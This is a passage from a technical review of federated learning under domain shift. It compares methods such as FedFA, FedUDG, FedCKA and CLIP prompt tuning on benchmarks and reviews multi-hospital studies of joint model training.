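FedFA draws the new mean $\hat{\mu}$ from a normal distribution around the old one, with variance $(1+\gamma)$ times the variance between the participant's own images. It draws the new standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}$ in the same way. Suppose the means of two channels vary between participants with variances of 4 and 0.25. FedFA turns each variance $v$ into $v/(1+v)$, which gives 0.8 and 0.2, then scales these to average 1, so the values of $\gamma$ are 1.6 and 0.4. Participants therefore multiply their own variances by 2.6 and 1.4, which trains the model on more variation in the channel where participants differ most.

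FedFA thus assumes that a new domain will differ from the participants in the same channels in which the participants differ from one another. Information from other participants seems important. On new data from the four participants in one photograph benchmark, accuracy was 78.5% with FedAvg, 79.5% with a version of FedFA in which participants used only their own variances, and 83.1% with full FedFA. When Zhou and Konukoglu left each participant out of training in turn, average accuracy on the absent participant was 64.3% with FedFA and 60.4% with FedAvg. FedFA therefore helped on unseen domains, but most of the gap in accuracy between unseen domains and the participants' own data remained.

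This adds only about 18 kilobytes of communication for a 99-megabyte model. Averages over many images reveal much less than FedDG's spectra, but they still describe a participant's typical image style, and Zhou and Konukoglu don't offer a formal privacy guarantee.

### Learning from participants without labels

All these methods need labels from every participant, which excludes clinics that have scans but no specialists with time to annotate them. *FedUDG* (Ren, Gan and Yu, 2026) lets participants without labels contribute. However, a model trained on its own predictions may reinforce its errors, especially on images in an unfamiliar style.

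Only participants with labels take part in the first 10 of 80 rounds. They train an encoder, a classifier and a set of anchors, which are directions in feature space that represent the classes. Participants without labels then join and receive two versions of the joint model. They train one, the student, while the other, the teacher, is a slowly changing average of earlier students. The teacher makes three predictions for each image, two with the classifier on slightly altered copies and one with the anchors. The student learns from these predictions only if all three give the same class with at least 80% confidence and their probabilities are similar. For every image, the student also learns to produce features from a heavily altered copy that are similar to the teacher's features.

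The server averages each group of participants separately and combines the two averages:

$$w = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{labelled}} + \alpha\, w_{\text{unlabelled}}, \qquad \alpha \le 0.5$$

This prevents a majority without labels from dominating the model. The anchors come only from participants with labels, so errors in guessed labels don't enter them directly. All participants upload an encoder and a classifier, and those with labels also upload the anchors. The assumption is that if the anchors and classifier agree about an image in one style, the features behind that agreement will also work in another style.

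The main experiment held out each PACS domain in turn. Three participants had labelled data from the other three domains, and six had unlabelled data from DomainNet, another image collection. FedUDG's average accuracy was 86.6%, and 83.1% when it ignored the participants with unlabelled data. The best rival method, which used only the labelled data, averaged 84.2%.

Access to more participants didn't help every method. Four earlier methods for unlabelled data, designed to work well on the participants' own data, scored at most 81.1%, below the 82.2% that FedAvg reached with the three labelled participants alone. Splitting the same domains among 12 labelled and 24 unlabelled participants lowered the score of one of these methods from 81.1% to 67.2%, while FedUDG's fell only to 85.6%.

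However, the held-out domains weren't entirely new. DomainNet contains its own sketches, paintings and photographs of real objects, so when PACS's sketches were the test domain, one of the unlabelled participants had sketches from DomainNet. A stricter test used DomainNet alone and excluded the target domain from both labelled and unlabelled participants. In that test, FedUDG was only 0.3 to 0.9 points ahead of the best method that used labelled participants alone. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, FedUDG ranged from 0.2 points behind to 1.8 points ahead. Ren and colleagues report that FedUDG had the highest average in 12 of 13 settings, but its advantage was small where the new domain was most clearly absent from training.

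They also tested a version with differential privacy. Each participant caps the length of every example's gradient, the list of slopes that determines the example's effect on the parameters. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to a parameter $\sigma$. This guarantees that adding or removing one example can make any outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small probability of failure.

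| Noise $\sigma$ | Privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ | Mean accuracy on unseen PACS domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | No guarantee | 86.57% |
| 1.0 | 16.94 | 56.72% |
| 1.5 | 8.46 | 42.30% |
| 2.0 | 5.66 | 24.54% |

Random guessing among the seven classes would score about 14%. Even the noisiest version has a weak guarantee, with a factor of $e^{5.66}$, or about 287. At $\sigma = 1.0$, the factor is about 23 million. The guarantee also does not cover the examples that labelled participants use to choose the final model.

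Ren and colleagues suggest that the capped gradients, the noise, the frozen parts of the network and a less reliable teacher may all contribute to the loss of accuracy. The size of the network probably matters too. Each of its roughly 11 million parameters receives its own noise, so at $\sigma = 1$ the noise vector is about 3,300 times as long as the cap on one example's gradient. Much of the noise cancels out over many steps, and larger batches would reduce its relative size, but participants with little data can't use very large batches.

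## Do the gains hold on cross-domain benchmarks?

Researchers usually test a new method for unseen domains on a few image collections, often with one participant per domain. Bai and colleagues instead compared 14 methods under common conditions, on seven datasets divided among 100 participants, and found that few reliably beat plain averaging.

The baseline is FedAdam, a variant of FedAvg, though the tables label it FedAvg. FedProx, SCAFFOLD and agnostic federated learning are methods for participants whose data differ. FedDG, FedADG, FedSR and FedGMA are methods for federations that face an unseen domain. The other six methods come from research on pooled data, and each participant runs them during its local training. IRM looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every domain. Fish aligns the domains' gradients, MMD and DeepCoral align their features, Mixup trains on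 blends of examples, and GroupDRO minimises the worst domain's loss.

Two of the datasets, PACS and the handwriting collection (here called FEMNIST), have already appeared in some form. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue slides from several hospitals. IWildCam contains photos of animals taken by fixed cameras, and each camera is a domain. In CelebA, the task is to recognise celebrities' hair colour, with gender as the domain. CivilComments involves spotting abusive comments across demographic groups, and Py150 involves completing Python code from many repositories.

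### Dividing the data

Bai and colleagues first assign domains to participants. If there are more participants than domains, each participant gets one domain and may share it with others. If there are fewer, each gets several domains that nobody else has. A parameter $\lambda$ then controls how strictly the data follow this assignment. With $n_d$ examples in domain $d$, $C$ participants in all and $C_d$ participants assigned to domain $d$, participant $c$ receives

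$$n_{d,c} = \lambda\,\frac{n_d}{C} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{a_{d,c}}{C_d}\,n_d$$

examples from that domain, where $a_{d,c}$ is 1 if the domain is assigned to $c$ and 0 if not. At $\lambda = 1$ everyone has the same mix, and at $\lambda = 0$ everyone has only their assigned domains.

On PACS, the training domains are cartoons (about 1,875 images) and sketches (about 3,143 images). At $\lambda = 0$, the rule gives 37 participants about 51 cartoons each and 63 participants about 50 sketches each. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a cartoon participant has about 47 cartoons and 3 sketches. At $\lambda = 1$, each participant has about 19 cartoons and 31 sketches. The total amount of data stays the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the data are divided.

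The main results list 100 participants for every dataset, but the IWildCam running times are for 243 participants, one per camera. Having one camera per participant would explain why the six methods that need several domains at each participant have no IWildCam score at $\lambda = 0$.

### How hard is each dataset?

A model can score low on an unseen domain because the domain is different or because the training was federated. Bai and colleagues estimate the two effects with separate ratios. For the domain effect, they train one model on pooled data and another on the same data plus four fifths of the unseen domain's examples. They test both on the remaining fifth and divide the first model's score by the second's. For the federation effect, they divide FedAvg's score by the pooled model's score, using new examples from the training domains. In both cases, a lower ratio means a harder dataset.

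| Dataset | Unseen-domain ratio | Federation ratio, λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| PACS | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Py150 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| CivilComments | 0.984 | 0.618 | 0.533 | 0.532 |
| CelebA | 0.661 | 0.760 | 0.805 | 0.797 |
| IWildCam | 0.449 | 0.869 | 0.714 | 0.571 |

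On IWildCam, a model without pictures from the new cameras achieves only 45% of the score of a model that has trained on most of them. CivilComments is almost the reverse, with little difficulty from the unseen domain and a lot from federation. PACS, a favourite in papers on new methods, is easy on both counts in this set-up. That is partly because of the choice of test domain, which seems to be photographs. (The appendix calls it "Painting", but art paintings already serve as the validation domain.)

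To three decimals, the IWildCam federation ratios equal the ratios between FedAvg's and the pooled model's scores on unseen cameras, so Bai and colleagues may have computed them from the wrong test set. If so, the ratios still measure the performance lost to federation, but that loss includes any extra difficulty on new cameras.

### FedAvg's scores

The next table gives FedAvg's scores on the test domains. The main tables label every score "test accuracy", but the appendix lists macro F1 for IWildCam and accuracy on class and method names for Py150. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into a score for each species, then averages those scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

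The scores for CelebA are probably worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. The appendix doesn't specify the measure, but FedProx scored 0.00 on CelebA at $\lambda = 0$ in all three runs, which is hardly possible for ordinary accuracy on a question with two answers. The scores for CivilComments are probably worst-group accuracy too.

| Dataset | Pooled data | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0 |
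|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FEMNIST | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Py150 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| IWildCam | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| CelebA | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CivilComments | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

On PACS, Camelyon17 and FEMNIST, dividing the data among participants lowers the score little or not at all. On IWildCam, the score falls 43% below the pooled score when each participant has only its own cameras, and most of that loss comes from the differences between participants. On CivilComments, most of the loss already appears at $\lambda = 1$, when all participants have the same mix of data, so heterogeneity can't be the main cause. Bai and colleagues attribute low federation ratios to trouble converging. Training ran for only 10 to 80 rounds, depending on the dataset, so some of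 these losses might shrink with longer training.

On Py150, even complete heterogeneity lowers performance by only 0.2% on new code from the training repositories, as measured by the federation ratio. But on repositories that were absent from training, FedAvg's score falls by 6%, from 0.683 to 0.641. Tests on the participants' own domains would not have shown this loss for newcomers.

On Camelyon17, the federated model beats the pooled one by about 5 points, several times the standard deviation over three runs. Averaging less often may be part of the reason. When Bai and colleagues kept the total computation on PACS fixed and reduced the number of rounds, accuracy on the unseen domain rose, peaked at about 10 rounds, and then fell. Gu and colleagues found a similar benefit from infrequent averaging with identical data. Still, Camelyon17 has only one test hospital, and one of the two models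 may have been better tuned than the other.

### Which methods beat plain averaging?

The fairest setting for comparing all the methods is $\lambda = 0.1$, where each participant has at least a few examples from other domains. The table compares FedAvg with whichever of the other 13 methods did best on each dataset.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Best other method | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.955 | FedDG | 0.947 |
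| Camelyon17 | 0.950 | GroupDRO | 0.953 |
| Py150 | 0.650 | IRM | 0.653 |
| IWildCam | 0.245 | SCAFFOLD | 0.255 |
| FEMNIST | 0.838 | FedProx | 0.864 |
| CivilComments | 0.347 | MMD | 0.613 |
| CelebA | 0.517 | Agnostic federated learning | 0.834 |

A different one of the 13 methods scores best on each dataset. On three datasets, the best method's lead over FedAvg is 0.01 or less, which is roughly what one would expect from picking the best of 13 similar scores. None of the four methods designed for unseen domains in federations scored best on any dataset. Choosing the wrong method can also lead to low scores. FedProx, the best on FEMNIST, scored 0.12 on CelebA, and Fish scored 0.35 on PACS.

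The large gains are on CelebA and CivilComments, where the test groups are subpopulations of the training data. Agnostic federated learning assumes that the new domain is a mixture of the old ones, which is true on CelebA. There it beats ordinary training on pooled data (0.77), but not IRM on pooled data (0.89). On IWildCam, where every test camera is new, it scored 0.03 at $\lambda = 0$, compared with 0.20 for FedAvg. With so many cameras, it may have given most of the weight to a few whose pictures were scarce or hard to classify.

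Bai and colleagues write that only FedDG beat FedAvg on CelebA, but their tables show eight other methods ahead of FedAvg at $\lambda = 0.1$, most by a much larger margin than FedDG.

FedAvg is hard to beat partly because the methods from pooled training rely on comparing domains, and participants have too little data to do this well. A participant with 47 cartoons and 3 sketches can't learn much about what cartoons and sketches have in common. At $\lambda = 0$, participants with a single domain can't make the comparison at all. On CelebA, which has only two domains and plenty of images, four of the six methods from pooled training scored at least 0.74 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

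Small local datasets probably also hurt FedGMA, which shrinks any change whose direction the participants don't agree on. When each participant has 50 images, much of the disagreement is noise. FedGMA scored only 0.73 on PACS. FedADG's problem is that it trains several competing networks and has tens of settings to tune.

Specialised methods often gain little even without federation, so federation isn't the only obstacle. In *Federated Domain Generalization with Data-free On-server Matching Gradient* (2025), ordinary training on pooled data averages 77.6% on the unseen domains of VLCS, compared with 78.2% for Fishr, which makes gradients behave alike across domains.

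Some of the methods also take far more computation. On CelebA, one round took 298 seconds with FedAvg and 9,232 seconds with FedDG. On IWildCam, FedDG took about five times as long as FedAvg.

### From 1 participant to 200

Bai and colleagues also varied the number of participants from 1 to 200 and report that accuracy fell from 90% to as low as 10% for the worst-performing methods. In the PACS experiment, with 50 rounds and one local pass per round, the accuracy of FedAvg and FedDG stayed roughly level. The methods taken from pooled training degraded badly beyond about 10 participants, even when every participant had the same mix of data. FedADG and FedSR failed beyond about 20 participants.

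These failures may depend on the settings as well as the methods, since FedADG scored 0.94 on PACS with 100 participants in the main results. Bai and colleagues still have a good case for testing with 50 to 100 participants, because a method that looks best with three may not work with more.

This result is compatible with the finding of Yuan and colleagues that more participants help. In their study, adding writers brought more kinds of handwriting into the training data, whereas here the same cartoons and sketches are divided among more participants. At 200 participants, each has about 25 images.

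The benchmark also has no local-only models, so it measures how much performance is lost by keeping data apart, but not how much each party gains by participating. FedAvg's 0.20 on IWildCam is poor compared with the pooled model's 0.34, but it could still be much better than the owner of one or two cameras could achieve alone.

### What do participants gain over training alone?

In *FedCKA*, Verhoog, Ünal and Caesar (2026) make this comparison for self-driving cars. They divided nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, among five participants by place, weather and time of day. Each participant trained the same detector, which finds cars, pedestrians and other objects from camera images and laser measurements. The score combines several aspects of detection and runs from 0 to 1.

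FedAvg did badly, with an average score of 0.37, weighted by the number of test scenes, compared with 0.57 for the local-only models and 0.66 for the pooled model. The participant with the most data, from clear days in Boston, fell from 0.64 alone to 0.37 with FedAvg, but the participant with only 13 training scenes, from rainy nights in Singapore, rose from 0.08 to 0.33.

The joint model's poor performance seems to come from how FedAvg trained it, either because of client drift or because 40 rounds were too few. Verhoog and colleagues instead blame the attempt to serve such different domains with one model. Their pooled model is evidence against this, because it is also a single model and scores between 0.58 and 0.68 in all five domains.

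FedCKA lets each participant keep some layers private. After local training, a participant runs ten of its own samples through its new model and the previous joint model, and compares how each layer represents them. It keeps the layers that changed most and shares the rest. This produces five related models instead of one. In the table, each cell gives the local-only score first and the FedCKA score second.

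| Trained on (scenes) | Boston, clear day | Boston, rainy day | Singapore, day | Singapore, clear night | Singapore, rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, clear day (265) | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.15 / 0.47 |
| Boston, rainy day (125) | 0.40 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.49 | 0.12 / 0.45 |
| Singapore, day (226) | 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.22 / 0.48 |
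| Singapore, clear night (71) | 0.26 / 0.45 | 0.23 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.53 | 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.19 / 0.53 |
| Singapore, rainy night (13) | 0.08 / 0.47 | 0.08 / 0.47 | 0.08 / 0.52 | 0.06 / 0.45 | 0.08 / 0.50 |

Every participant does better on its own domain with FedCKA than when training alone, but the two largest participants gain only 0.01 and 0.02, while the two smallest gain 0.35 and 0.42. Over three runs, FedCKA closes 75% of the gap between local-only and pooled training.

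The gains are larger when models are tested on other participants' domains, where the average across the 20 cells rises from 0.27 to 0.51. FedAvg's model averages only 0.36 over the five domains, but it still beats the local-only models on domains other than their own. A fleet that might be sent to Singapore therefore has a strong reason to join, whereas one that drives only in Boston in good weather has almost none.

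However, a participant can get some of these gains without joining. In Boston, the local-only model trained on clear days scores 0.60 on rainy days, compared with 0.51 for the rainy-day participant's own model. Copying this larger neighbour's model would therefore have helped the rainy-day participant, though less than FedCKA, which scores 0.63.

The joint models learned from all five domains, while each local-only model learned from one and was tested on four new ones. The table therefore shows how much members learn from one another. It doesn't show how well the joint models generalise to an unseen domain, which would require testing them on a sixth domain, such as snow, that took no part in training.

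The results also come from one detector and one dataset, and only three test scenes represent rainy nights in Singapore. Oddly, one version raised the average from FedAvg's 0.37 to 0.60 even though the participants kept only 0.7% of the parameters private at the end of training. FedBN, which keeps the normalisation layers private (about 0.2% of parameters), reached only 0.41. A few layers seem to cause much of FedAvg's failure, and they may well be different layers in another network.

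### Is it variety or quantity?

A new party gives the joint model both more data and more varied data. In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of quantity and variety in a study of mental workload. They measured eye movements, pupils, heartbeat and other signals in 83 people. Everyone did a memory test, and each person also drove in a simulator, played two video games or did both. The researchers then trained models to tell high demand from low demand. All training used pooled data, so the study tests the value of variety without the complications of federation.

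The researchers removed each activity from training in turn and tested the model on it. The table compares these results with those of a model trained on other people doing the same activity. The scores are AUCs, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Test activity | Trained on that activity | Trained on all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Memory test | 0.766 | 0.713 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.784 | 0.719 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.878 | 0.786 |
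| Driving | 0.879 | 0.411 |

Training on the other activities works fairly well for three activities. For driving, the model does worse than guessing, which means it tends to rate undemanding moments as more demanding than demanding ones. It also makes these ratings with high confidence, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.07 to 0.45.

Oppelt and colleagues cut the mixed training set down to the size of each single-activity set to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. At equal size, variety raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.51 compared with training on driving alone, which transfers poorly to the other activities. When driving was the test activity, variety lowered the AUC by 0.10 to 0.17. In the remaining comparisons, variety made little difference, with average gains of 0.02 and 0.03 for the two network sizes. Adding data without adding variety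 had no consistent effect.

The mixed model significantly beat the best single-activity model in only one of eight comparisons, so variety mostly protects against relying on one bad source. That is still useful, because a hospital choosing whose model to borrow can't know in advance which source will suit it.

Yuan and colleagues found a clearer benefit from variety with handwritten digits, but their new writers came from the same population as the old ones, and everyone's labels meant the same thing. The signals seem to mean something different in driving. Pupil size was the best single predictor in the memory test, with an AUC of 0.80, but reached only 0.64 in driving, where eye movements reached 0.83. The labels also differ, because low demand means resting in the driving data but an easier version of the task in the memory test.

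The drivers were also mostly different people from the gamers, recorded at another time with a different set-up. Both groups took the memory test, so Oppelt and colleagues could estimate how much these differences mattered. Training on the gamers and testing on the drivers lowered the AUC by about 0.10 on the memory test and by 0.46 on driving. The change of group therefore explains only about a fifth of the loss on driving.

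Training on data from the activity being tested did help. When the training set included other people's driving, the AUC for driving was 0.845, compared with an average of 0.484 for models trained on a single other domain. A federation may therefore gain more from one participant in the kind of setting where the model will be used than from several participants elsewhere.

### Do pretrained models change the ranking?

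Many recent studies start from CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of images with text. CLIP can classify images it was never trained to classify, by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Participants usually leave the model unchanged and train a prompt, a short list of numbers that they add to its input. According to *FedMVP* (Singha, Roy and colleagues, 2025), the prompts can amount to as little as 0.37% of the network, so participants have very little to send.

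With CLIP, different methods now score almost the same on PACS. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) reports domain-generalisation results on PACS for four ways of training prompts. They score 98.3% to 99.0% on paintings, 99.0% to 99.8% on cartoons and 99.8% to almost 100% on photographs. For comparison, FedRD averaged 71.5% on unseen PACS domains. However, the confidence of FedOTP's predictions on paintings differs from their accuracy by about 4 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for the other three methods.

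These scores may reflect CLIP's original training more than federated learning. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which very probably included many cartoons, sketches and paintings, so it can have been trained on a domain that is absent from every participant's data. Any test of this kind should therefore include CLIP without further training as a baseline, to separate what federated training adds from what the model could already do.

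Further training can even damage that ability. Singha and colleagues say that ordinary prompts overfit to participants' own data and so work less well on new classes and domains. Their method computes the prompt from the image and from descriptions of each class, such as "two legs" and "beak" for a hen. Some of these attributes also apply to classes no participant has seen, such as a seagull. They report that the method scores 1.6 to 2.3 points higher than other federated methods for CLIP across 20 datasets, in tests that include new classes and domains.

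This advantage doesn't show whether the older ranking still holds, because none of the rival prompt methods that Singha and colleagues describe are among Bai and colleagues' 14 methods. Methods such as FedSR and FedADG train the encoder, which these studies leave frozen. Scores on PACS could no longer separate the methods anyway. *Federated Domain Generalization with Domain-specific Soft Prompts Generation* (2025) also uses a frozen CLIP, but adds tests on DomainNet, holding out each domain in turn. DomainNet has 345 classes and six domains, including quick drawings and infographics. It is a harder test, but its images are still of a kind common on the web.

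Bai and colleagues' own results suggest that federated training can still hurt performance when the model is pretrained. For CivilComments they used DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, and FedAvg scored 0.36 at best, compared with 0.54 on pooled data. MMD reached 0.63 on the same divided data, so the choice of method mattered a great deal there.

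## What have hospitals that trained models together found?

Unlike most benchmarks, studies that use real hospitals' records test joint training on naturally occurring differences, such as different scanners, gaps in the records and doctors who outline the same tumour differently. In these studies, a joint model usually works better than a single hospital's model on patients from other hospitals. The evidence that it also works better on a hospital's own patients is weaker, except for hospitals with very little data.

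### Patients at hospitals outside the group

The largest study, *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022), built a model that outlines glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. It covers 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Sixteen sites had earlier contributed 231 cases to a public dataset, which the researchers used to train a starting model. Another 49 sites then trained it further with FedAvg for 73 rounds, with the public data included as one more participant. The remaining six sites, with 590 cases, took no part in training.

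The researchers measured accuracy by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by their combined size. If the model marks 100 points, the expert marks 80, and 60 points are in both outlines, the score is (2 × 60)/(100 + 80), or 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1. The table gives the starting model's score on cases that the participating sites held back from training, and how much the final model improved on that score.

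| Region | Starting model's score | Improvement, participants | Improvement, six outside sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour (the most active part) | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core (relevant to surgery) | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour, with surrounding swelling | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

If these are percentages of the starting score, the score for the tumour core rose from 0.62 to about 0.82 for participants. (For the whole tumour, the abstract gives 23% instead of 16%.)

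The final model was clearly better than the starting model, including at sites that hadn't helped train it. But the starting model wasn't one that a site had trained on its own data alone, so these figures don't measure how much a site gains by taking part. They also combine the effects of more varied data and more data, because the 49 sites added about 4,400 training cases to the original 185.

Pati and colleagues also tested a preliminary model from a smaller federation, trained on the public data and cases from 19 sites. The final model used 30 more sites and over twice as many cases, but it wasn't significantly better on data from outside sites. This fits the calculation for a model that is a single average, where the first few participants bring most of the improvement. There may also have been little room to improve, since the preliminary model's errors were already within the range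 of disagreement between human experts.

The researchers also compared the federated model with an ensemble from the four sites with the most data. Each site trained the starting model further on its own cases, and the ensemble averaged the four models' predictions. The federated model wasn't significantly better, although the ensemble used about a third of the federation's data. Pati and colleagues take this as a sign that even large sites can benefit from collaboration. However, the ensemble is itself a form of collaboration, and the comparison doesn't show how any one site's model would have done alone. The test had only 154 cases, so it could also have missed a small difference.

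*Federated learning improves site performance in multicenter deep learning without data sharing* (Sarma, Harmon and colleagues, 2021) is a smaller study that does compare the joint model with each hospital's own. The models were trained to outline the prostate on MRI scans at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the State University of New York (SUNY) Upstate and the National Cancer Institute (NCI). Each institution used 80 patients for training and 20 for testing. The institutions deliberately didn't standardise how they made or outlined the scans. Since all three had the same amount of data, the server weighted each institution by its model's latest validation score. The researchers then tested every model on 343 scans from a public competition dataset. The table gives average Dice scores.

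| Model | NCI patients | SUNY patients | UCLA patients | Outside scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.720 | 0.872 |
| SUNY | 0.887 | 0.906 | 0.768 | 0.838 |
| UCLA | 0.777 | 0.575 | 0.883 | 0.812 |
| Federated | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.889 |

On the outside scans, the federated model scored 0.017 higher than the best local model and 0.077 higher than the worst, and both differences are statistically significant. As in the study of mental workload, an outsider benefits mainly by avoiding the risk of using a poor local model.

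The improvement was larger on the other participants' patients, where the local models averaged 0.76 and the federated model 0.895, a difference of 0.13. On the outside scans, the difference was only 0.05. The outside scans may have been easier to outline, but one would also expect a smaller gain when none of the training data come from the same source as the test scans. Tests on other participants' patients can therefore exaggerate how much a joint model helps non-participants.

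NCI's model may have done best on the outside scans because its training data were more varied, since only half of NCI's patients had a coil in the rectum during the scan. With only three institutions, though, many other explanations are possible. The federated model also had three times as much training data as each local model, so this study can't separate the effects of variety and quantity.

The third test on facilities that took no part in training comes from primary care. In *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026) used records of sick children from health facilities in Tanzania and Rwanda. They trained models on 30 facilities with at most 500 patients each and tested them on 18 others chosen at random. The models predicted eight diagnoses, including malaria, anaemia and pneumonia,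 from 30 variables such as temperature and test results.

Not every facility records the same variables, so the researchers designed FedMoDN, a model made of separate modules. It begins with a list of numbers that represents the patient. Each variable has its own small network, which updates this list, and each diagnosis has another, which turns the list into a probability. A clinic without a haemoglobin test skips the haemoglobin network. The server averages each network over the facilities that trained it, giving each facility equal weight. During training, the variables come in random order and the model makes predictions after each one, so it learns to work with incomplete information.

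Trottet and colleagues compared FedMoDN with FedMLP, a conventional federated network that takes a fixed set of inputs and replaces missing values with averages. They scored models by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises what share of a model's positive predictions are correct as it finds more of the patients with the disease. Perfect predictions score 1, and random guesses score roughly the share of patients with the disease. At the outside facilities, FedMoDN averaged 0.80 and FedMLP 0.77, and both did significantly better than local-only models.

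Choosing the outside facilities at random makes this a fairer test of newcomers than the other two. But it is easier in one important respect, because the diagnoses come from ePOCT+, the software that guides health workers through each consultation, rather than from the health workers' own judgement. Facilities can differ in their patients and in how staff record symptoms, but the same rules produce the diagnosis. A hospital whose doctors diagnose by a different standard would probably be a harder case.

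### A participant's own patients

The prostate study's results don't clearly show the better performance at each site that its title describes. Compared with the model each institution trained on its own data, the federated model scored 0.005 lower on patients at NCI, 0.026 lower at SUNY and 0.002 higher at UCLA. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't demonstrate the expected benefit, and suggest that the task was too easy, since every local model already did well on its own institution's patients.

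In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, Ren, Park and colleagues (2025) found much the same with far more data. They used records of about 80,000 operations in Gainesville, Florida, and 29,000 in Jacksonville to predict nine complications, training on earlier operations and testing on later ones. The table gives the AUC for predicting an intensive care stay of more than 48 hours from information available before surgery.

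| Model | Gainesville patients | Jacksonville patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gainesville | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Jacksonville | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Federated | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Pooled | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Each local model did well at its own hospital and worse at the other, while the federated model did fairly well at both. The federated model did not beat either local model at that model's own hospital, and at Jacksonville it did slightly worse. Both hospitals took part in training, so this result doesn't show how well the federated model would work at a third hospital.

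The other complications followed a similar pattern. On each hospital's patients, the federated model's AUC was between 0.02 lower and 0.03 higher than that of the hospital's own model. The largest gain was for wound complications in Jacksonville, where the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.71. Compared with the other hospital's model, the federated model's AUC was up to 0.05 higher in Jacksonville and 0.04 to 0.12 higher in Gainesville.

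Missing data may explain part of the difference between the hospitals. The code for the planned operation helps to predict how long a patient will need intensive care, but it was missing from 36% of Jacksonville's records and only 5% of Gainesville's training records. The Gainesville model was therefore trained on few patients without a code. Ren and colleagues found 267 operations where this model gave a false alarm about intensive care but the federated model didn't, and 191 long stays that only the federated model predicted. The code was missing for 45% of the first group and 53% of the second. These rates are above Jacksonville's 36%, but not by enough to show that missing codes caused most of the errors.

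The researchers also cut Gainesville's data to the size of Jacksonville's. The federated model's AUC for long intensive care stays in Jacksonville rose from 0.87 to 0.89, matching the local model, while performance in Gainesville fell markedly. Giving a smaller hospital more influence can help it, but this experiment also discarded most of Gainesville's training data, which may explain much of the drop there. Ren and colleagues suggest instead that each hospital train the finished joint model further on its own patients.

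As with the lenders and the self-driving cars, sites with little data have more to gain from training together. In the study of clinics, both federated models did significantly better than local-only models on the participating clinics' own patients. One clinic had very few cases of anaemia or malaria. Its local model missed the obvious link between haemoglobin and anaemia, and relied on implausible variables such as neck stiffness. FedMoDN learned from the other clinics to use haemoglobin for anaemia and the malaria test for malaria. Jacksonville could learn most such patterns alone from its more than 18,000 operations, but a clinic with fewer than 500 patients often can't.

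EXAM, one of the best-known hospital federations, involved 20 institutions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Dayan and colleagues (2021) trained its model to predict how much oxygen patients would need, using chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results. According to Ren and colleagues, the model was 38% more generalisable than local models, measured by AUC. An AUC can't exceed 1, so if this is a relative increase, the local models averaged at most about 0.72 in that comparison. The federated model could therefore gain a lot because the local models did poorly on other hospitals' patients. The percentage alone doesn't show how much better the federated model was for a hospital's own patients or for patients outside the federation.

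### Comparisons with pooled data

Researchers can compare a federated model with a pooled one only if they can pool the data, and many of the federations that most need joint training can't. Pati and colleagues, for example, couldn't collect the scans from all their sites. They cite earlier simulations, by some of the same researchers, in which federated and pooled training performed almost identically on the same task. The two hospital studies that made a direct comparison each used data from a single health system or project, where the parties may differ less than unrelated hospitals do.

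In Florida, the federated model's AUC was between 0.02 below and 0.01 above the pooled model's for predictions made before surgery. The loss in AUPRC was larger in Jacksonville. For long intensive care stays, the pooled model scored 0.77, while FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD scored 0.71 to 0.72. Correcting for client drift with FedProx or SCAFFOLD therefore made little difference here. It helped slightly more when the model also used measurements taken during surgery, where SCAFFOLD scored 0.76, FedAvg 0.74 and the pooled model 0.80. Some of the remaining difference may be because each hospital cleaned and scaled its data separately for federated training, while the pooled model used common settings.

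In the study of clinics, FedMoDN performed as well as a pooled model of the same design on patients from the participating facilities. At outside facilities, both FedMoDN and FedMLP did better than the pooled model. Trottet and colleagues suggest that combining updates acts as regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely. In their view, noisier updates and equal weights for all facilities stop the largest ones from dominating.

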